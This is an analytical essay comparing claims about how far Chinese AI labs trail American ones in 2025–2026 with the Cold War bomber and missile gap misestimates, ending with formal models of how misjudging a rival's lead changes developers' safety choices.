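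Sacks gave his figure while warning that overregulation could end America's lead. He therefore made the race argument from an accurate estimate, and better information about China's position would probably not change his mind. His argument depends on how much a rule slows developers. If China advances as fast as American labs did before the rule, the rule would have to slow those labs by half to erase a six-month lead within a year, and by three quarters to erase a nine-month lead. A duty to publish safety protocols would not slow them that much.

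Others gave similar figures. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-allied think tank, who put China about seven months behind in spring 2026. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek R1, Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. companies are helping China win the AI race* reported that most experts its author spoke to put China at most six to nine months behind, "if at all". Epoch AI's measurements support the range but not the "if at all", since the lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never been shorter than four. The essay also said R1 replicated OpenAI's o1 only a month after OpenAI unveiled it, which is roughly right for the full version of o1, but OpenAI had released a preview four months before R1.

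Dario Amodei made a narrower estimate in May 2026, when he said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cited both events as evidence of how quickly an American lead can shrink. K3 rivaled the best American models on several benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not measure the cyber capabilities Amodei had been talking about. In cyber, K3 was still far behind the American frontier when UK AISI and CAISI tested it a week after the announcement. The upper end of Amodei's range looks too long, since UK AISI had put open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber overall.

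Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is almost certainly wrong for total spending. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese governments probably spend more on AI than American federal and state governments do, but that American private investment far exceeds China's.

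Wang may have meant military spending, given his audience. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, so his ratio would imply a Chinese military AI budget of around $5.4 billion. That is not absurd for a country of China's size, but no reliable public figure exists to check it against.

In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks. Altman wanted billions of dollars in government funding so that OpenAI could keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer. No such project has come to light since.

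Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, made the boldest recent claim in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", published on 18 July 2026, two days after Moonshot announced K3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) summarises his argument that K3 had cut China's lag, conventionally put at six to eight months, to something like "a matter of weeks".

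Fedasiuk was right about the Artificial Analysis index, on which scaling01's conversion gives a lag of five to seven weeks. Almost everyone who looked at more than that index came up with a longer lag:

- Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in coding sessions, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports. That implies a lag of between three and a half and six and a half months. Ball works for a competitor, but he also called K3 "a very good model".
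- Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who strongly supports open models, suggested three to five months.
- *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, and warned that few people had yet been able to try the model.

People disagree about how far China lags partly because they measure the lag from different dates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". One of them was Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 replaced it in June. Measuring from the day American labs surpassed a level of capability, rather than the day they first reached it, makes any follower look closer, and the error is largest just after a new American release.

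| Date | Claim | Nearest measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No sign of one since | Too high |
| 2023 | Wang: China spends three times as much on AI | US private investment far larger | Too high in total, unknown for the military |
| March 2025 | Experts: six to nine months behind at most, "if at all" | Average of seven months, minimum of four | Accurate, except for "if at all" |
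| Spring 2026 | Mahmood: about seven months behind | Eight months | Accurate |
| May 2026 | Amodei: six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities | Four to seven months in cyber overall | Roughly accurate, perhaps too low |
| June 2026 | Sacks: six to nine months behind | Six to eight months | Accurate |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk: a matter of weeks behind | Three to seven months in general ability | Too high |

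"Too high" here means the speaker overestimated China. On capability, the people in Washington who gave a figure in 2026 mostly got it right, and the clearest overestimates came in the first days after K3. But this sample favors well-informed people, because someone who can quote a lag in months has probably read the evaluations. Johnson's warning that China "will overlap us" contains no number, so it can't be checked in the same way.

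### Forecasts of China's progress

Forecasts have often erred the other way, by underestimating China. In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the physicist Steve Hsu, a longtime promoter of Chinese science, reported that the investors, officials and researchers he had met in China showed little interest in an AI race. They were quietly confident that if anything important happened, they could catch up a few years later. The writer Gwern relayed Hsu's account in a comment reprinted by Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, and supposed that America would reach AGI a year or two before China. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1.

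The Chinese government seems to have been just as surprised. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Beijing neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek until the company released its V3 and R1 models. If he is right, knowing all of Beijing's plans would not have helped an American analyst predict R1.

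Before K3, the common mistake was to treat a shortage of chips as a hard limit. A week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Its founder, Dylan Patel, said afterwards that a talented team and strong research had made up for much of the shortage. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

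*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Amodei and many others had not expected a Chinese model to approach America's best for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested it would happen in the first quarter of 2027. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent the next day, which may mean investors were surprised too, although chip shares were already falling. Shares in the Chinese AI developer Z.ai fell by almost 30 percent, which looks more like fear of a new competitor than a higher opinion of Chinese AI.

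Whether those forecasts failed depends on what Amodei and Musk meant by approaching the best. K3 arrived about half a year early if they meant placing high in popular rankings, but it fell short if they meant equal ability. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described a "Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule" on the day of the release, but cyber tests a week later contradicted that. scaling01's projected date for matching Mythos Preview, March 2027, is within the quarter Musk named.

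Chinese AI advances that come earlier than forecast also get more attention than those that come later. State of AI Report tracked a forecast that a Chinese model would take first place in LMArena's overall ranking. At the last update before the forecast was due for grading in October 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five, but none had taken and held first place. A missed forecast like this does not move markets, so a list of memorable surprises will make forecasters seem to underestimate China more than they do.

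People who underestimate how advanced China's AI used to be can overestimate how fast it is improving. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as going from up to five years behind to just a few months behind, almost in the blink of an eye. A gap of a few months is a reasonable estimate, but the lag measured by Epoch AI has never exceeded 14 months since 2023. A reader who believes that China has just made up more than four years will naturally expect it to be ahead soon.

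Americans may also be underestimating China by measuring the wrong things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National orchestration and provincial competition* argues that they judge the AI race by benchmarks, data centres and timelines to AGI, while China wins markets with products that are good enough and very cheap. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who treats a six-month lead in models as a lead in AI generally, but it is no reason to expect Chinese models to catch up faster.

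If Moonshot built K3 mostly by distilling American models, American companies could slow Moonshot down by blocking the practice. Ball and Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, both thought that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot reported that changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as its predecessor, K2. Distillation may still have helped, and even a small contribution could have saved Moonshot some weeks.

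By November 2026, commentary had reversed. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described developers squeezed by a new Commerce Department rule and by American labs' measures against distillation. Z.ai had delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

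Within four months, commentators went from announcing that China had caught up to predicting a dire future for it, while broad measurements of its lag in 2026 stayed between about four and eight months. Forecasters underestimated Chinese labs' speed before R1 and, less clearly, before K3, and some overcorrected after each release. This record doesn't support a confident prediction of when China would overtake the United States. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, but only if the US government leaves their access to American compute open.

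### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

There is much less evidence for claims about China's intent. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Obsolete searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found none. The few mentions of AGI were all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The commission also defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds, which makes it hard to know what China was supposedly racing towards. Obsolete claimed only that the commission had not shown that China was racing, and left open whether it was.

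Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful claim in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The absence of a Chinese programme in 2024 does not refute this forecast, but the forecast cannot justify Helberg's claim about the present.

China's national plans focus more on adopting AI than on building AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It sets adoption targets that rise from 70 to 90 percent, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national economic plan released in March 2026, Beijing does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial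 intelligence", but that wording does not suggest a crash programme. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests wide use more than superhuman ability.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reads these plans as a continuation of the party's long-standing approach, which is to ask what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had earlier recommended a Manhattan Project. *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper from its research staff, still describes a contest over the global balance of power, but one with "divergent national strategies".

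Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. When Chinese labs released strong models in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder. It might have reacted very differently if it had been waiting for proof that AGI was within reach.

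"Dangerous fiction" is Ó hÉigeartaigh's term for the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could ever challenge it. He argues that American officials who believe the story will make policy for a rival that does not exist and pass up chances to cooperate on safety. He also argues that the story could become true, because Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race if Washington races and treats AGI as the decisive weapon.

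There is some evidence for the first part. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant told her that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The second part is plausible but remains a prediction. American pressure has been intense since 2022, and China's visible response has been to seek self-sufficiency in chips and spread AI through industry. It would also be wrong to call the rivalry as a whole a "fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept it as inevitable for now.

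### Founders, secrecy and changes of plan

The strongest reply is that companies, rather than governments, are building these models. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to reach AGI. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese labs really have that aim, but Lambert, who has visited several of them, believes most want to build the best intelligence possible, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The American government has no Manhattan Project for AGI either, but that doesn't mean American companies aren't racing to build it.

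Chinese labs have far less money than American ones. Transformer notes that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graylin estimates total annual spending at $50 to $80 billion in China and more than $1 trillion in the United States. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, also think that real AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world, so they would not spend everything on larger language models even if they could. But DeepSeek came close to the frontier before Beijing took notice of it, so the government's relaxed attitude is only modest reassurance about what the country's labs can do.

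China could also be hiding a programme. Published plans would not reveal it, just as none revealed the original Manhattan Project. The computing power would be harder to hide. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralise it, and Moonshot's dependence on overseas data centres is hard to reconcile with an all-out national effort, in which the government would presumably find domestic chips for one of its best labs. Beijing may instead be keeping those chips for a secret project, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

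China's plans can change too, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China is "not presently" racing. In Gwern's scenario, the American lead that was supposed to win the race causes it. America reaches AGI first and shows it off, Xi Jinping realises his mistake, and China begins a national effort within the year.

But Xi committed China to open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3. Giving away the weights of the country's best models makes little sense for a government that expects AGI to decide who dominates the world. Ball attributes the policy mostly to strategic blindness, and partly to Chinese labs lacking the chips to serve customers themselves. Under either explanation, the Chinese government does not currently see these models as a decisive weapon.

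On the public evidence, the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI is an overestimate. This is less certain than the conclusion that China has not yet caught up, because outsiders cannot test a government's intentions. The evidence for a race would be much stronger if Beijing began pooling the country's chips for a single project or told its leading labs to stop publishing their models' weights.

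## Why estimates of a rival go wrong: the bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s, American analysts knew even less about their rival, because they could not count most Soviet weapons, let alone test them. Twice that decade, they forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many long-range weapons as it actually did. The CIA has since declassified many of the forecasts, so anyone can compare them with the real numbers.

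The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services' intelligence staffs tried to agree on a judgment. An agency that disagreed could add a footnote with its own figures.

### The bomber gap

At a 1955 air display in Moscow, the Soviet air force showed off the Bison, a jet bomber apparently able to reach the United States. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft, probably every Bison in existence, seem to have flown past more than once in different formations, so observers counted at least 20. Analysts then assumed there could be up to 40 in all, because some of any air force's planes are always out of service.

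In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a slower, propeller-driven heavy bomber. They forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The CIA (1956) admitted in that estimate that analysts could not judge the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". The analysts reasoned instead that Soviet leaders would build the bombers because they would need them to attack American nuclear forces until missiles were ready.

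To meet the forecast, Soviet factories would have had to build about 26 heavy bombers a month for three and a half years. Analysts later concluded that Bison production had peaked at three or four a month and Bear production had averaged about two at most.

| Forecast made in | Heavy bombers in 1959 | Heavy bombers in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 (jets only) | none given |
| March 1956 | 700 | none given |
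| 1957 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–150 | 100–200 |

The Soviet Union never had more than 150 intercontinental bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as refuelling tankers, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA.

The CIA's U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases soon showed no Bison bombers, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100. But the forecasts took much longer to come down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates for the White House. In 1957 analysts put the existing force at only 90 to 150 bombers and tankers, yet still expected 400 to 600 by 1960. Only in 1958, about three years after the air display, did they conclude that Soviet planners had probably decided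 against a rapid build-up.

### The missile gap

By then the agencies were already making a similar mistake about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. Until early 1957 they had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, a forecast Garthoff considers fairly accurate. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched two satellites that autumn.

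The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) based its estimate on four known launches from one test range. The agencies now thought that the Soviets might be running a crash programme. They expected up to ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy objected that the launches had been mainly for satellites and that tests of a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

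In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that the Soviets had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. The slow testing had changed the panel's description of the programme much more than its forecast of missile numbers.

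*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the later forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. The table adds the September 1961 figures from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Forecast made in | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
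| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA director | | | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | | | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | | | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
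| Real number | | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for the following year. The forecast of September 1961 was right.

The Soviets had built so few launchers because their first ICBM, the SS-6, was a poor weapon. It was twice the size of American missiles and used a supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. Soviet leaders deployed four and waited for a smaller missile, the SS-7.

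American analysts learned this slowly. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites, which ended the flights over their territory. The first usable film from an American spy satellite arrived that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. Analysts identified two ICBM bases in satellite photographs from that summer, and in September the agencies cut their estimate, almost four years after the forecast of 500.

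The satellites had covered only a little more than half of the likely areas, but partial coverage can rule out a large force even when it cannot rule out a small one. If a country scatters ten bases at random and a satellite photographs half the territory, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand. If there are only two bases, the chance of missing both is one in four.

### How analysts misread the evidence

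Analysts forecast 500 missiles without knowing Soviet plans. CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) explains that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily, "in the absence of evidence on Soviet intentions", to measure how fast the Soviets could build missiles. That was a sensible question, but the answer is a maximum, which is easy to mistake for a prediction. Even in February 1960, when analysts were trying to predict the real force, they based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on that of two.

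Calculating how many missiles the Soviets would need made the high estimates look more plausible. One *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs in mid-1961 would almost certainly let the Soviets severely damage American bomber bases. If Soviet leaders wanted that ability, 500 was about the right estimate. But nobody knew whether they wanted it or would pay for it.

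In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators were suspicious, and Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing partly to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. He had some reason to ask, since a government can change its intentions faster than its rival can build a defence. But an estimate that leaves out intentions will be too high whenever a rival does less than it could.

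Analysts also assumed too readily that a large force would follow the first working weapon. They expected the Soviets to mass-produce the Bison bomber and then the SS-6 missile, but Soviet leaders were dissatisfied with both weapons and moved on to something else. Continued testing of the SS-6 was the best available evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely, but it was misleading, partly because the Soviets also used the rocket to launch spacecraft.

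US intelligence agencies sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for months in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy took the pause as a sign of technical trouble. The Air Force concluded that the missile was finished and that the Soviets were already deploying it. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people interpret ambiguous information to fit what they already believe, and that they see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. The second tendency would make a pause look like part of a schedule.

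Jervis warned that people who turn out to be right were not necessarily more open-minded. Some just started with a better theory. The Army and Navy's low forecasts could therefore have come from luck, self-interest or good analysis.

The missing launch sites caused the same kind of disagreement. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, an already known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible, because the U-2 had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union, but the explanation became less convincing as the search went on.

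### Bluffs

The air display worked because the aircraft were real and the assumption about planes out of service was reasonable, even though the count was wrong. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later did something similar in his statements about missiles. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that November he said a single factory had produced 250 in a year.

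CIA analysts accepted the Soviet claim of ICBM mass production as fact in June 1959. They had some reason to believe it. The CIA had noted in its 1957 estimate that Soviet statements of this kind had usually reflected real achievements, and the ICBM test and the satellites had just provided two more examples. Khrushchev's bluff about the size of his force was credible because his earlier claims about the technology had been true.

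Penkovsky said the aim was to make Western governments plan as if the Soviet Union already had enormous military power. If so, the bluff worked, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles.

### Unequal penalties

Analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because underestimating a rival might leave the country open to a surprise attack, while people at the time saw overestimating one as only "over insurance", in Garthoff's phrase.

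Unequal penalties can have a large effect on estimates even when everyone is honest. Suppose planners face a penalty of *u* for each missile by which their estimate is too low, and *o* for each missile by which it is too high. They minimize the expected penalty by choosing the number that has a probability of *u*/(*u* + *o*) of being at least as high as the truth. If the penalty for guessing low is nine times as large, they should use a number that has a 90 percent chance of being high enough. A reader who mistakes that number for the most likely figure will overestimate the rival.

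Garthoff thinks policymakers should have chosen whether to plan for the most likely threat or the worst one, and that analysts made that choice for them by hedging. He also doubts that guessing high did little harm. Analysts almost always treated Soviet plans as fixed, even though those plans could depend on what the United States built in response to the estimates.

### Budgets and elections

The Air Force, which flew American bombers and would operate the country's land-based ICBMs, gave the highest missile forecasts. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and usually gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

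But budgets cannot explain the whole error. The CIA and the State Department had no missiles to buy, yet their forecasts were also far too high. In June 1961 the State Department's were even higher than the joint estimate. The Army and Navy did best, but in August 1960 they forecast more than twice as many launchers for mid-1963 as the Soviets turned out to have. A service's interests are a reason to check its figures and may roughly indicate whether they are too high or too low, but not by how much.

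*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a declassified recollection by an intelligence official, describes how John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. American newspapers were crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers. In August 1960 most of the intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets had about ten, though they disagreed bitterly about future numbers. Kennedy therefore had official support for saying that a gap might open, but the secret estimates did not support the newspapers' figure.

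Much of the evidence that could have calmed the debate was secret. When the CIA lowered its bomber figures in November 1956, it could not tell most members of Congress about the U-2. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more funding, or that the White House had reduced the new ones to save money. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had the same difficulty at Johnson's hearing in 1960.

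Scholars of threat inflation have mostly studied governments that exaggerate threats. Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that public debate failed to correct inflated claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion, partly because the White House controlled the secret intelligence. In 1960 the White House's critics were the ones who exaggerated, and secrecy again hindered correction because the evidence that made the threat look smaller was secret.

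### The spending that survived

Correcting the bomber estimate probably saved some money, because the White House used the U-2 photographs to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers. The United States still built 744 B-52s by 1962. It had other reasons to want them, so the bomber gap can explain only part of that number.

The missile correction had less effect. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued in 1961 that the planned American force was too large because it was based on an exaggerated estimate, and he worried that it might provoke a Soviet build-up. In November, two months after the agencies had cut their estimate, the administration set the number of ICBMs at 1,200. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and missiles, had pushed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as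 the country eventually built, according to the military writer John Gresham.

According to Weapons and Warfare, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained in 1967 that the United States had built its Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles as insurance against a possible Soviet build-up that had not happened. The corrected estimate came early enough to affect those programmes, but by then they had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. Kennedy had also just won an election in which he promised to close the gap.

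The Soviet build-up did come later. The Air Force had forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers for 1966, and the Soviets reached that number in 1971. After years of overestimating the Soviets, the agencies began to underestimate them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* reports that forecasters in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. The size of that force was probably one reason for the Soviet effort, as Kaysen had feared, but Khrushchev's successors also wanted to expand the armed forces as a whole.

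### Underestimates, and a reasonable mistake

The best-known underestimate of the period was about the Soviet atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949 the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years, largely because they lacked good uranium ore. But they found ore in Eastern Europe, and spies in the American project gave them a working design.

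Groves treated a scarce material as a hard limit, but the Soviets got around it, partly by copying. Forecasters who thought a chip shortage would keep Chinese labs away from the AI frontier made much the same mistake.

After the surprise of 1949, analysts overcorrected. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 25 bombs, when according to Garthoff they had no stockpile of ready weapons. Garthoff also lists several underestimates from the 1950s that never became political issues, including Soviet military manpower early in the decade and medium-range bombers from 1954 to 1957, the same years in which analysts greatly overestimated heavy bombers. People who know only about the bomber and missile gaps will think American intelligence leaned more towards overestimation than it did.

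The Allies also overestimated the threat of a German atomic bomb during the Second World War, but their fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. Its conquests gave it uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in Norway. The Allies had no good way to learn that the German army had lost interest in a bomb by 1942. In November 1944, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far behind. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was no longer a threat.

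The CIA's own summary, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". This seems fair for December 1957, when analysts had just watched the Soviets launch an ICBM and two satellites and had few other sources. It is less convincing for August 1960, when analysts had searched for launch sites for more than two years without confirming one outside the test range, yet the Air Force raised its missile forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700.

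### Counting missiles and testing models

The biggest difference between Soviet missiles and Chinese AI is that outsiders can test the AI. American analysts waited almost four years for solid evidence about Soviet launchers, while UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. They also published their results, whereas the U-2 photographs stayed secret. If analysts misjudged the present capability of a public Chinese model by a factor of 35 to 50, the error could hardly last a month.

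People can accept every test result for two AI models and still disagree about the gap between them, because the models can be close on one benchmark and far apart on another. Counting missiles did not create this problem, since everyone could agree on what a launcher was and analysts could use satellite images to settle how many there were.

The comparison with the 1950s is closer for forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. An estimate of what Chinese labs could build with their chips is not a prediction of what they will build, just as the CIA's figure of 500 missiles was not a prediction. The comparison is also closer for the number of chips China has, for unreleased models, and for what the government intends to do with them. Developers' announcements somewhat resemble the Moscow air display, since the scores they report can be accurate but selective. If Chinese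 labs stopped releasing their best models' weights, analysts would again have to judge some of a rival's most important technology without direct access to it.

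## Models of how a perceived rival changes the choice of safety

When American analysts overestimated the Soviet Union, the most visible result was weapons built against a threat that had not appeared. Overestimating an AI rival could also do harm by leading developers to skip safety work to stay ahead. Since 2013, researchers in several fields have built mathematical models of that choice. They invented most of the numbers, so the models cannot predict what American or Chinese developers will do, but they can help identify which beliefs about a rival would change a developer's behaviour, and in which direction.

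### A race in which safety costs speed

Several later models extend the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

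A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's safety is *s*, the expected payoff is therefore *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for each loser.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the best team's lead over the second. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

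*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it.

This formula measures a developer's lead as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. In a hypothetical case where complete safety delays the developer by ten months, a six-month lead counts as 0.6.

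### A leader who misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assume that whatever teams know about each other is correct. The following example, which is not in their paper, uses their formula but lets a team be wrong about its rival, with enmity at 1 and a true lead of 0.6. It also assumes that the rival sees the leader's choice and cuts its own safety only as far as it must to win.

| Lead the leader believes it has | Safety it chooses | Winner | Disaster risk |
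|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Rival | just over 70% |

A leader that overestimates its rival doubles the risk and gains nothing, since it would have won anyway. Underestimating the rival is also dangerous, because a leader that thinks it is 0.9 ahead can lose to a rival with a safety level just under 0.3.

The harm from overestimating a rival depends on enmity (*e*). At *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety, but mistaking it for 0.2 raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. At *e* = 0.2, either belief leads to complete safety, so the overestimate does no harm.

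A leader can also misjudge the rival's enmity. In the derivation, the second team decides whether to overtake, so how much it dreads losing limits how safe the leader can be. With a lead of 0.6 and a true enmity of 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety. A leader who thinks the rival would find losing as bad as a disaster chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40 percent risk. American officials could make this mistake about China even if they judged every Chinese AI model correctly.

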